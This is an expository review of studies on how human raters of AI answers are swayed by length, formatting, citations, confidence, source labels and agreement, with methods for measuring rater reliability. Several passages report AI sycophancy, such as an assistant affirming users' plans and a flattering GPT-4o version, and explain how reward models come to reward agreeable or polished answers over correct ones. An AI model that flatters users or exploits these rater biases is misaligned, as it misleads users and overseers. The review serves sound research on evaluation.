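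One group's assertiveness ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with another group's quality scores, and complexity ratings had a correlation of 0.53. Because different people gave the two sets of ratings, an individual rater's impression of an answer can't explain these correlations. But raters were asked "How assertive and persuasive is the response?", and a good answer is more persuasive than a bad one, so the assertiveness correlation is weaker evidence about tone than the error rates are. Answers from Cohere's Command 52B were less assertive than other models' answers of the same rated quality, so a model doesn't have to be assertive to score well.

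### Length and headings in the PRISM dataset

PRISM covers many more people and a wider range of questions. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues collected it in late 2023 from crowdworkers living in 35 countries. Each participant held up to seven conversations, some on any subject they liked and others about their values or a controversial topic. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. After each conversation, participants rated their favourite opening answer on seven attributes, including factuality, creativity and safety.

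In October 2026, Chen and colleagues published a reanalysis of 29,347 of these answers. They used policy capturing to compare answers to the same message and adjusted for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen. The table shows how much the rating changed when a feature rose by one standard deviation and the other features stayed the same.

| Feature of the answer | Change in rating (points) |
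|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Freedom from defects such as cut-off endings | +1.58 |
| Caution phrases, such as advice to see a professional | +0.05 |
| Informational density | −0.51 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 |

Of the 12 measured features, length had the strongest association with ratings, although the survey had no question about how long participants wanted answers to be. The best and worst answers in a typical conversation were 52 points apart, and a difference of one standard deviation in length was associated with about a tenth of that gap. Together, the 12 features raised the explained share of the variation in ratings from 19.5% to 25.6%. Chen and colleagues therefore did not measure most of what made participants prefer one answer to another.

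Participants also saw longer answers as more "factual and informative", with a standardised association of 0.09. The association was 0.01 for informational density, the text measure the researchers had designed to match that attribute. When they used the length of the chosen answer instead of how much longer it was than its rivals, the associations were 0.16 for length and 0.00 for density. Answers with more lists and headings seemed slightly more helpful (0.07) and more creative (0.06), though formatting is not an obvious sign of creativity. All of these associations are small.

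### Is the length effect in PRISM a halo effect?

A rater who sees three full paragraphs may assume that the writer knows the subject, and so judge the answer accurate. But there are also good reasons to think that length carries real information.

One is the wording of the question. Participants rated whether an answer was "factual and informative", and a longer answer usually does contain more information. Informational density can't capture this, because it counts numbers and capitalised words per 100 words. A 40-word answer with two of them and a 120-word answer with six both get a score of five. The median answer in PRISM was only 57 words, so many participants may have wanted to know more.

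The density measure also doesn't test whether a sentence is true. "In 1850, Napoleon won the Battle of Boston" is nonsense but has a very high density, 50 per 100 words. The near-zero association between density and perceived factuality may therefore mean either that participants ignored factual content or that the measure failed to detect it. Nobody fact-checked the answers, so we don't know whether the longer ones were more accurate.

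Participants also gave length more weight where there was probably more to say. Its effect on the rating rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation of prompt length, and it was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback rewarded length less in their other conversations, while those who asked for more detail rewarded it more. The pattern remained when Chen and colleagues used only requests from earlier conversations. So at least part of the length effect is a preference that people can describe. About 24% of participants asked for a longer answer at least once and 7% for a shorter one, although the automatic coding missed most indirect requests.

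The figure of 5.56 is probably not a pure effect of length either. In later turns, when participants compared two answers from the same model, the association with length was only 1.84 points. Answers from one model are likely to differ in fewer ways than answers from different models, so part of the larger figure may come from unmeasured qualities that go with length. The study is observational, so it can't separate these qualities from length itself. Raters rewarded long answers and thought of them as factual, which is consistent with a halo effect, but the study doesn't show that length misled them.

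### One general impression or seven separate ones

For each of the 21 models, Chen and colleagues also averaged participants' ratings of its chosen answers on each of the seven attributes. The averages for different attributes had a mean correlation of 0.92 across models, so people usually saw a model they considered factual as fluent, creative and safe too. The researchers called the mean of the seven attributes "common perceived quality". It was fairly repeatable, with a correlation of 0.69 between two halves of the raters.

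This closely resembles Thorndike's army ratings and is open to the same objection. Some models available in 2023 were better than others at nearly everything, which would produce a high correlation without any halo effect. Averaging over many raters doesn't remove an impression they share. The averages also describe whole models and cover only answers that participants had already picked as their favourites, so they can't show whether one participant's liking for an answer influenced all seven ratings they gave it.

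After the researchers removed the common dimension, each model was still somewhat stronger or weaker on particular attributes than its general standing would suggest. They then tested whether these differences mattered to participants who said they cared about those attributes. For example, they checked whether participants who put a high priority on factuality gave higher ratings to models that other participants had found factual.

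On the paper's scale, the average match between participants' priorities and their ratings fell from 0.93 to 0.29 (standard error 0.08) after the researchers removed the common dimension. When they deliberately paired each priority with the wrong attribute, such as safety with creativity, the average was −0.06. Participants as a group could therefore tell the attributes apart to some extent, and a single general impression doesn't explain all of their ratings. But the drop suggests that much of what looks like a judgement of one attribute is shared with the other six.

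### Experiments on length and confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that length can mislead. The researchers had models answer exam and trivia questions, then explain those answers at different lengths and with different levels of confidence. Changing the explanation did not change whether the answer was right. In this part of the study, 179 people estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

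Participants believed long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The extra words did not help participants tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Shown a random correct answer and a random incorrect one, they would have rated the correct one as more likely to be right 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare statements. Guessing would give 50%.

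These participants were mostly lay raters judging difficult subjects. In the exam experiments, when they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. They had little to go on except the explanation, so the result may not apply to people who can check what they read.

Confident wording also had a strong effect, with participants trusting "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. Relying on confidence makes sense when confident answers are right more often, so this effect isn't necessarily a bias. When Steyvers and colleagues selected only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability for its answer, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Ordinary answers may contain some of this information too. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable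 to Answer"* (2026), people perceived genuine answers as more confident than made-up ones. Hosking's assertive answers, by contrast, came from models told to sound knowledgeable whether or not they were, so raters had less reason to rely on their tone.

### Where the experiments disagree

A moderately confident tone can be more persuasive than a very confident one. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 people how strongly they believed a claim, showed them an AI response, and then asked again. The responses varied in how much supporting detail they gave, such as sources and statistics, and had one of three levels of confidence. Detailed responses with a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Highly confident responses also shifted beliefs, but persuaded fewer people to switch sides. These results may differ from those of Steyvers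 and colleagues because the participants had already stated a view. Someone who already disagrees may be more suspicious of a very confident response than someone who has no idea of the answer.

More detail sometimes lowers ratings of accuracy. In a puzzle task with 210 people, described in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), participants gave an AI model's generic messages an average of 77.6 out of 100 for correctness. The average fell to 67.3 when the messages described the moves in more detail, and to 56.1 when they also expressed doubt. Participants who could see the board gave 53.7. The model was wrong about most of the pieces, so the detailed and hedged messages brought people's judgements closer to the truth.

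The puzzle results may differ from the exam results because the puzzle gave people something to check the details against. If so, detail reassures readers who can't check it and helps those who can to find mistakes. No experiment discussed here tested this directly by giving the same answers to both kinds of reader.

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, showed 24 professionals GPT-5's answers to 15 questions based on a standard test of critical thinking. In seven of the answers, the researchers had replaced the conclusion with a wrong one but left the reasoning intact. Participants rejected an estimated 54% of the wrong answers of medium length, compared with 25% of the short ones and 31% of the long ones. But there were only two or three wrong answers of each length, and the margins of error overlap. The medium-length answers may just have contained the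 most obvious mistakes. The longest answer had only 150 words, so the experiment didn't test the kind of long answer that people often get from an assistant.

Hosking and colleagues also found that quality scores rose with length only up to a point, after which answers became repetitive and scores fell. Together, these results suggest that even lay raters don't simply score longer answers higher.

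There is less experimental evidence about fluency. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters compared human-written scientific texts with a language model's paraphrases of them. They tended to prefer the paraphrases for clarity and excitement, and slightly preferred them for authenticity too, although the paraphrasing instructions had not mentioned authenticity. A halo effect of clear writing could explain this, but there is no objective measure of authenticity to show whether the raters were wrong. In interviews afterwards, five of the raters generally expressed negative views of AI writing. People's opinions of a style may therefore be a poor guide to how they will rate it, at least when they aren't certain who wrote the text. The PRISM figures on lists and headings are only correlations, and an experiment that changed only the formatting would provide better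 evidence.

### Does the effect persist with stronger models?

Nobody has shown that style's effect on ratings has disappeared, but there is little direct evidence that it is as large with newer models. Hosking's models and those in PRISM date from 2023. Steyvers and colleagues used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. The newest model known to have written answers for one of these experiments is GPT-5, released in August 2025, and that experiment had only 24 participants. The puzzle study, which used GPT-4.1, found that some kinds of detail reduced trust.

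The older figures need new tests before they are applied to current models. A length limit cut off about 13% of the answers in PRISM mid-sentence. Preferring the longer of two such answers is different from choosing between answers of 400 and 800 words.

A more accurate model also gives raters fewer false statements to accept, so the same leniency does less harm. But its remaining mistakes are probably harder to notice, and raters may depend more on style as a result. Replacing the raters with AI models would not obviously help, since *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that AI judges also ranked longer medical answers higher.

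Repeating Hosking and colleagues' experiment with a current model would show which of these changes matters more. Fact-checking would be the difficult part, because the model's mistakes would be rarer and less obvious than those models made in 2023.

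## Do raters defer to answers that seem wise or authoritative?

A rater may prefer an answer because its source seems to have better knowledge or judgement than the rater does. This impression is called perceived wisdom, and deference means accepting or preferring an answer because of it instead of assessing the content. In experiments, people often follow an AI system when they can't check its answer, even if it gives no reasons. But most of these experiments measure whether people take advice, not how they choose the better of two answers.

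### Halo effects, deference and reasonable trust

Suppose a rater scores an answer about a drug interaction 90 out of 100 for accuracy without looking anything up. The answer's neat layout may have made the content seem right, which would be a halo effect. The rater may have assumed the assistant knows more about drugs and stopped evaluating the answer, which would be deference. Or the rater may have checked many of the assistant's earlier answers about drugs and found nearly all correct, which would make the high rating reasonable.

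Reasonable trust depends on how often the source is right. Take a question with two options, and suppose that the rater's own assessment gives the assistant's choice a 30% chance of being correct. If the assistant picks the correct option 90% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the rater's, the probability that its choice is correct is

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.79

The rater should therefore accept the answer despite their doubts. If the assistant is right only 60% of the time, the probability is 0.39, and the rater should reject it. A rater who ignored those doubts would use 0.90 and 0.60 instead, and would accept the answer in both cases.

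Philosophers disagree about whether people should ever set their own reasons aside like this. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that users should treat the output of a demonstrably superior AI system as one reason among others, not as a replacement for their own. One of his grounds is that AI systems are opaque and give few signs of when they are failing.

Experimenters can distinguish the three explanations by changing one thing at a time:

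| Change | Halo effect of style | Deference | Reasonable trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better layout, same content and source | Rating rises | Rating rises if the source now seems wiser | No change |
| Same text, different named source | No change | Rating changes if one source seems wiser | Rating changes if one source has a better record |
| Rater learns that the source is often wrong | No change | Rating may stay high | Rating falls |

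Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, separated the effect of a text from the effect of its label. They showed participants replies to patients' questions, some written by physicians and some by a chatbot, and varied whether the label named a physician or the chatbot, independently of who had written the reply.

Changing only an answer's style can't separate a halo effect from deference, because polish may also make the source seem wiser. Another approach is to cut the answer down to just its verdict.

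### Following advice without good reasons

In *Right, No Matter Why*, Sergeeva et al. (2023) told 300 people that they were testing an AI assistant for detecting health misinformation. Participants rated ten health claims from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true), saw the assistant's verdict, and could then change their rating. In one condition, the assistant said only that the claim was likely to be true or false, and it was wrong half the time. More than half of the participants moved their ratings towards its verdict.

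In other conditions, the assistant added a plausible or poor explanation. A poor one might mention cats when the claim was about humans. The type of advice made some difference, but often less than receiving any advice. A bare verdict has hardly any style, so a halo effect is unlikely to explain why participants followed it. Reasonable trust is harder to rule out, because participants may have assumed that a fact-checking system was usually right.

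*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) describes a similar experiment about sacrificing one life to save five. The researchers varied whether the advice was for or against the sacrifice, whether it included an argument, and whether it came from ChatGPT or an unspecified "moral advisor". As the title indicates, ChatGPT's advice influenced people even without an argument. A record of correct answers is a less likely explanation here, because such dilemmas have no agreed answers.

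### Giving up on "I don't know"

For *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that rarely appear in text online so that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong. Participants got six questions and could decline to answer any of them.

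Some participants had access to AI advice and others did not. In the first four experiments, those with access could choose whether to see it, and in the last it appeared automatically. In the last three experiments, some participants also gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and received nothing for declining to answer.

| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
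|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI advice answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have gotten questions wrong that they would have gotten right without it. They were also much more confident. In the second experiment's condition without payment, confidence averaged 76 out of 100 for people with AI advice and 30 for people without it.

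Payment made people only slightly more willing to decline questions. In the third experiment, it raised the share of questions declined by people with AI from 2% to 8%, reversing about a fifth of the 30-point drop caused by AI access. It also raised the share among people without AI, so the gap between the groups did not shrink. In the second experiment, payment had no significant effect on declining, perhaps because participants read about it only once, at the start.

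It affected accuracy more consistently among people with AI. In the third experiment, they asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they answered more questions correctly. But following the AI still cost them money. The percentages imply that paid participants with AI lost about 6 cents per question, and those without it about half a cent.

Marcoccia and her co-authors argue that this can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Newer models the researchers tried were often right about five of the six questions, so someone used to such models might reasonably have expected good advice. It may also be easier to type a suggested answer than to leave a blank, especially when mistakes aren't penalized. The researchers say they can't yet tell whether trust, ease or fluency explains the effect.

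### Does trust follow a source's record?

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people adjust to an assistant's accuracy. Participants first answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of them with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth conversation showed how much this record affected the assistant's influence.

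When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted helpful assistants 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the consistently unhelpful assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, though the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive. So people can base their trust on a source's record, but only if they are told whether its answers were correct. Their trust tended to start high and fall after mistakes, rather than build up as the assistant proved reliable.

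The questions were so difficult that people in a preliminary test got only 47% right when choosing between two options, slightly below chance. Participants therefore often had little knowledge to help them judge the advice. Lay raters also have little to go on when they judge an unfamiliar subject, and they usually won't find out later which answer was correct.

### Visible reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before their final answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that showing these steps to users can encourage deference. The steps resemble human deliberation, so readers may come to see the model as able to reason. That alone isn't a reason to defer, since everyone can reason but most people aren't qualified to calculate a drug dose. Readers must also believe that the model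 reasons better than they do, and they get that belief from the common idea that machines are precise and objective.

Lack and colleagues make a conceptual argument and don't report an experiment of their own, but they cite some relevant findings. In one study of clinicians, an AI system's explanations contradicted known medical facts, and some participants took the contradiction as a sign of superior knowledge, responding that "the model must know something I don't".

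*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested several kinds of explanation with 25 people per condition, who had a stake in judging correctly. It measured false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. People who saw the model's reasoning accepted 64.5% of its answers, and 41.9% of those were wrong. Those who saw a summary of the reasoning accepted 58.5%, and 43.6% of those were wrong. False trust was especially high when the explanation only supported the answer, and lowest when it gave points both for and against.

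The groups were small, and these percentages depend partly on how many wrong answers the researchers put in the test, so they don't show how often people would be misled in ordinary use. But the comparison between one-sided and balanced explanations suggests that people respond to an explanation's content and don't simply defer to anything that looks like reasoning.

### Citations as signs of authority

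A citation can make an answer easier to check, but it can also impress a reader who never opens it. The best evidence from preference data comes from *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which collected 12,652 votes from users who asked a question, saw answers from two anonymous models with web search, and chose between them. The researchers added features of the answers to a Bradley-Terry model, so the coefficients are on the same scale as the difference between two answers' rewards.

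Answers with more citations did better, with a coefficient of 0.21. In about 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. The coefficient was 0.29 for the number of supporting citations and 0.27 for the number of irrelevant ones. An answer that led by one unit on the paper's normalised scale in either kind of citation would have about a 57% chance of beating an otherwise equal answer. The number of contradicting citations had no significant effect.

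One explanation is that users take citations as evidence of research and don't check them. Bai and colleagues' raters also often chose answers with web addresses that did not work. But the Search Arena result is only a correlation. An answer with more cited claims contains more claims, which users may like for other reasons, and an "irrelevant" page may still be on a related topic that interests them. Lack and colleagues say that even random supporting material can increase trust, citing Ding and colleagues' work on citations.

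Users responded to the kind of source cited as well as the number of citations. They tended to prefer answers that cited technology sites (0.07), community blogs (0.06) and social media such as TikTok (0.06), and to vote against answers that cited Wikipedia (−0.07). This suggests that they were not simply choosing the most scholarly-looking source. Miroyan and colleagues looked at rejected answers and suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad, or unsuitable for questions about recent events.

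### Moral expertise and source labels

An answer can seem wise even when readers don't know who wrote it. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. The raters found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but not significantly more nuanced.

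*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) found a similar preference among 299 US adults, who rated GPT-4's moral reasoning above that of university students on almost every measure, including intelligence and trustworthiness. Participants in both studies didn't know the source of the answers, so an AI label can't explain the preference. The model may have given better advice or just written it better. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, favours the second explanation.

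Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tried to reduce differences in style by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example. They also used 20 dilemmas published after the model's release, since GPT-4o might have seen some of the earlier columns in training. Participants in their pilot study, who didn't know the source, still chose GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. One example may not have removed every difference in style, but the result makes it less likely that style alone explains the preference.

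In the main experiment, 642 people each took part in one of three conditions. Those who saw only the dilemmas chose advice from a human expert over an AI 72.6% of the time. Those who read both pieces of advice with correct labels chose the human's 53.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for those who read them without labels. The labels therefore reduced the AI's share from 53.7% to 46.8%, even though both groups read the same advice. In a Bradley-Terry model, that is a change of about 0.28 in the reward gap.

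Other studies found that people rate a text lower when they think an AI wrote it. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, participants rated advice labelled as human 0.28 standard deviations more reliable than advice labelled as AI. Adding a human to the AI label did not make the advice seem more reliable. The labels did not affect how easy participants found the advice to understand, so they did not create a general halo effect. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* reports that Rubin and colleagues found, across nine studies with 6,282 people, that identical AI responses seemed more empathic when participants thought a human had written them.

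This seems to conflict with the film experiments, in which people readily followed an AI, and with Jones and colleagues' finding that AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. The subject may explain part of the difference, since Meincke and colleagues note that people generally trust algorithms more for objective decisions than for moral ones. The AI and human advisers in Jones and colleagues' experiment also wrote different arguments, so those percentages don't measure the effect of a label.

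### Preferring answers that agree

Raters may also prefer an answer because it agrees with them. This would make them less likely to defer to an authoritative answer that contradicts what they already believe. Marcoccia and colleagues summarise research on human advisers showing that people usually give advice too little weight and move only about a third of the way towards it.

Participants in *Critical or Compliant?* trusted a model mainly when they agreed with its answer, even if its reasoning was flawed. Those who agreed were also less likely to notice the flaw. It is unclear whether agreeing made people less careful or whether missing the flaw left them with no reason to disagree.

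Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, studied a decision that people already had a view on. Participants decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some had no discussion. After exclusions, the sample was 572 people, including the human advisers. The researchers truthfully told participants whether their adviser was an AI or a person, but only 64% of those with a human adviser believed they had talked to one. Excluding those who doubted this hardly changed the results.

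Participants rated the AI advisers as more rational (by 0.98 standard deviations) and more trustworthy (by 0.92) than the human ones. Yet average donations did not differ significantly: £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice. The evidence that advice had no effect was only weak to moderate, so a difference of a few pounds remains possible.

Agreement may explain why the ratings and donations diverged, since an adviser who supports someone's existing plan gives them little reason to change it. The AI affirmed what participants were planning to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. Participants also rated both kinds of adviser as less manipulative when they seemed more agreeable. When they named an amount, AI and human advisers suggested nearly the same donation, about £36 on average. Some of the AI's higher ratings may reflect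 effort, since it wrote about eight times as many words and explained its recommendations more often.

The unchanged donations don't rule out a problem for reward models. Preference data records how people judge an answer, not what they do afterwards, so an agreeable adviser can earn a high reward without influencing any decision. The 2025 version of GPT-4o that users found excessively flattering made this problem widely known.

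Raters probably defer more to authoritative-seeming answers when they have no opinion, and more strongly favor answers they agree with when they do. For example, few people remember the uniform in a film, but most have some idea of how much they want to give to charity. Favoring agreement is sometimes reasonable. If two answers contradict each other and the rater's own view is right 80% of the time, choosing the answer that matches it picks the correct one 80% of the time. Choosing the more authoritative-looking answer is better only if it works more than 80% of the time.

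An assistant's agreement may also make people defer to it more over time. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) examines people who ask an assistant to settle personal questions, such as whether to leave a job. In data from 1,015 people who interacted with sycophantic AI, models biased towards a particular perspective led people to ask for such judgements more often.

### From advice to preference data

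Most of these experiments gave people one piece of advice and recorded whether they followed or trusted it, but raters usually compare two anonymous answers that both come from AI models. A reward model learns only from the difference between the two, so a general trust in AI, or dislike of it, would shift both answers equally and have no effect. Perceived wisdom affects the data only when one answer seems to come from a wiser source than the other, perhaps because it has more citations, visible reasoning or a more assertive tone.

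Two conflicting answers may also make raters more careful, because they can't accept both. False trust was low among people who saw points for and against an answer, which is consistent with this, but that experiment did not ask anyone to compare two answers.

The results on declining to answer may be more relevant. Ouyang and colleagues generally told raters to skip items that needed expertise they lacked, which works only if raters notice that they don't know enough. In the film experiments, people almost stopped declining once they had a fluent answer, even when it appeared without their asking for it, as it does for raters. Raters may therefore judge many items they should skip. The experiments can't be used to estimate the size of this effect in raters, though, because the film participants supplied an answer rather than comparing two, and nearly all of the advice was wrong.

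Approval ratings from ordinary users may reward deference more directly. Cheng and colleagues cite an analysis of real conversations which found that users can give higher approval to "disempowering" exchanges, such as ones where the assistant wrote a sensitive personal message for them word for word.

Search Arena and Meincke and colleagues' experiment both recorded choices between two answers, but Search Arena is observational and the experiment used moral dilemmas with no answer key. A more direct test would pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, and randomly give the incorrect one citations that seem to support it, irrelevant citations or none. If citations made raters choose the incorrect answer more often, the researchers could then tell some raters how often the answer's source had been wrong before. Raters who relied on the source's record should then choose its answers less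 often, while those impressed by the citations alone might not change their choices.

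## How can a rater's reliability be measured without an answer key?

Most prompts in preference data have no answer key, so developers usually judge a rater by whether other raters make the same choices, or whether the rater makes the same choice when shown the same responses again. These comparisons can reveal random noise, but they miss a bias that a rater applies consistently and shares with colleagues. Someone has to check at least some of the answers independently to find such a bias.

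### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Two raters who choose between two answers by tossing coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of judgements on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each option. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

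For example, Ana and Ben compare the same 100 pairs of answers:

| | Ben chooses the left answer | Ben chooses the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ana chooses the left answer | 48 | 2 |
| Ana chooses the right answer | 2 | 48 |

The two raters agree on 96 of the 100 pairs, so their observed agreement, p_o, is 0.96. Each chooses the left answer half the time, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.92, which is very high.

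But Ana and Ben may both be choosing the longer answer, apart from two slips each. If the longer answer is better in only 40 of the 100 pairs, each is right about 40% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Two careful raters who are each right 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would agree on only 68% of the pairs and have a kappa of 0.36. A developer who chose raters by kappa would therefore keep Ana and Ben over the more accurate pair.

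Kappa also depends on how common each judgement is. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had two language models sort other models' replies into three categories. The two models agreed on 95.8% of the replies, but kappa was only 0.77. This implies that they would have agreed on about 82% by chance, because most replies belonged in the same category. Agreement rises when a project drops the judgements that conflict most, so a figure calculated after filtering, like the one for HelpSteer3, is a poor measure of the raters' reliability.

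### Estimating each rater's error rate

When two raters disagree, kappa doesn't show which of them is wrong. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the raters' error rates and the correct labels together. If raters label answers as safe or harmful, the method gives each rater one rate for missing harm and another for seeing harm that isn't there. For choices between two answers in random positions, one accuracy figure per rater is enough. The steps are:

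1. Treat the majority's choice in each pair as provisionally correct.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy from how often they made the provisionally correct choice.
3. Recalculate the probability that each answer is the better one, giving more weight to the more accurate raters.
4. Estimate the raters' accuracy again from these probabilities, and repeat until the figures stop changing.

The third step can overturn a majority. Say that Carla is right 90% of the time, and Dev and Eva are each right 60% of the time. Carla prefers the left answer and the other two prefer the right one. If their mistakes are independent, the odds in favour of the left answer are

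(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4

so the left answer has an 80% chance of being better.

The method can find these accuracy figures without an answer key because they affect how often the raters agree. Carla agrees with Dev on 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 58%, of the pairs, and she agrees with Eva equally often. Dev and Eva agree with each other on only 52%. If a is Carla's accuracy, then

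(2a − 1)² = (2 × 0.58 − 1)² / (2 × 0.52 − 1) = 0.64

which gives a = 0.9. However, a = 0.1 also solves the equation. If Carla were right only 10% of the time, and Dev and Eva 40%, all three would agree with one another exactly as often as before. The method arrives at 90% because it starts from the majority vote, which amounts to assuming that raters are usually right.

It also assumes that the raters' mistakes are unrelated. Ana and Ben break this assumption because they both choose long answers. Farid, who is right 80% of the time, would agree with each of them on only about 44% of the pairs. From the agreement rates among the three raters, the method would estimate that Ana and Ben are right 98% of the time and Farid 44%, when the true figures are about 40% and 80%.

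### Separating a strict rater from a poor answer

Some datasets contain scores as well as choices, and a strict rater's 3 may mean the same as a generous rater's 4. The many-facet Rasch model, which education researchers use for exams with several markers, estimates how strict each rater is and adjusts for it. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, applied this version to summaries that raters had scored from 1 to 5:

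ln(P(score c + 1) / P(score c)) = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the severity of the rater, δ is the difficulty of getting a high score on the attribute being rated, such as fluency, and τ_c is the difficulty of moving up from score c to the next one.

For example, suppose a summary has a quality of 1.5, the attribute being rated has a difficulty of 0.3, and the threshold between scores of 3 and 4 is 0.2. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the right-hand side is 1.5, so a 4 is about 4.5 times as likely as a 3. For a strict rater with a severity of 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.5, so a 4 is about 1.6 times as likely as a 3.

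An analyst has to infer these quantities from the scores, which is possible only if raters score some of the same summaries. A rater who gives those summaries lower scores than colleagues do is strict, but if every rater sees different summaries, low scores could come from a strict rater or from poor summaries.

When a rater compares two answers, severity cancels out. If the rater's impression of each answer is its quality minus the rater's severity, the difference between the impressions is

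(θ_A − ρ) − (θ_B − ρ) = θ_A − θ_B

A halo effect that adds h to the impression of answer A alone doesn't cancel:

(θ_A + h − ρ) − (θ_B − ρ) = θ_A − θ_B + h

If answer B is better than answer A by 0.5, the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a 38% chance of being chosen. A halo of 0.8 in A's favor raises this to 57%, so raters will choose the worse answer more often than not. Correcting for raters' severity can improve a dataset of scores such as PRISM, but it doesn't change a direct choice between two answers.

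The model doesn't automatically remove halo effects from scores either. If every rater favors headings, answers with them get a higher θ. If only one rater does, that rater's scores will be further from the model's predictions, and an analyst may notice. *Rating the Raters* (2026) advises analysts to treat this kind of misfit as information about the raters, the items or the quality under study, and not to adjust the model until it disappears. Some extensions of the model relax its assumptions. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that analysts typically assume a rater is equally strict with every subject, which may be unrealistic if the rater is biased towards some of them.

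### Rasch models and ratings of AI

Researchers have recently begun to apply these models to ratings of AI output. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applies one to OpenAI's summarization data to separate the quality of the summaries from the raters' habits. Besides severity, it discusses centrality, a tendency to give too many scores near the middle of the scale.

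*Bias and Reliability in AI Safety Assessment* (Niu, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) analysed 36,400 safety ratings of AI-generated conversations. Detection rates were 39.1% for Asian moderators and 28.7% for White moderators. The ratings alone can't show whether one group raised false alarms or the other missed real problems. In simulations, diverse teams of eight to ten people were more than 70% reliable, compared with 62% for smaller and more homogeneous teams. Because the teams differed in both size and diversity, this comparison doesn't show how much diversity helped.

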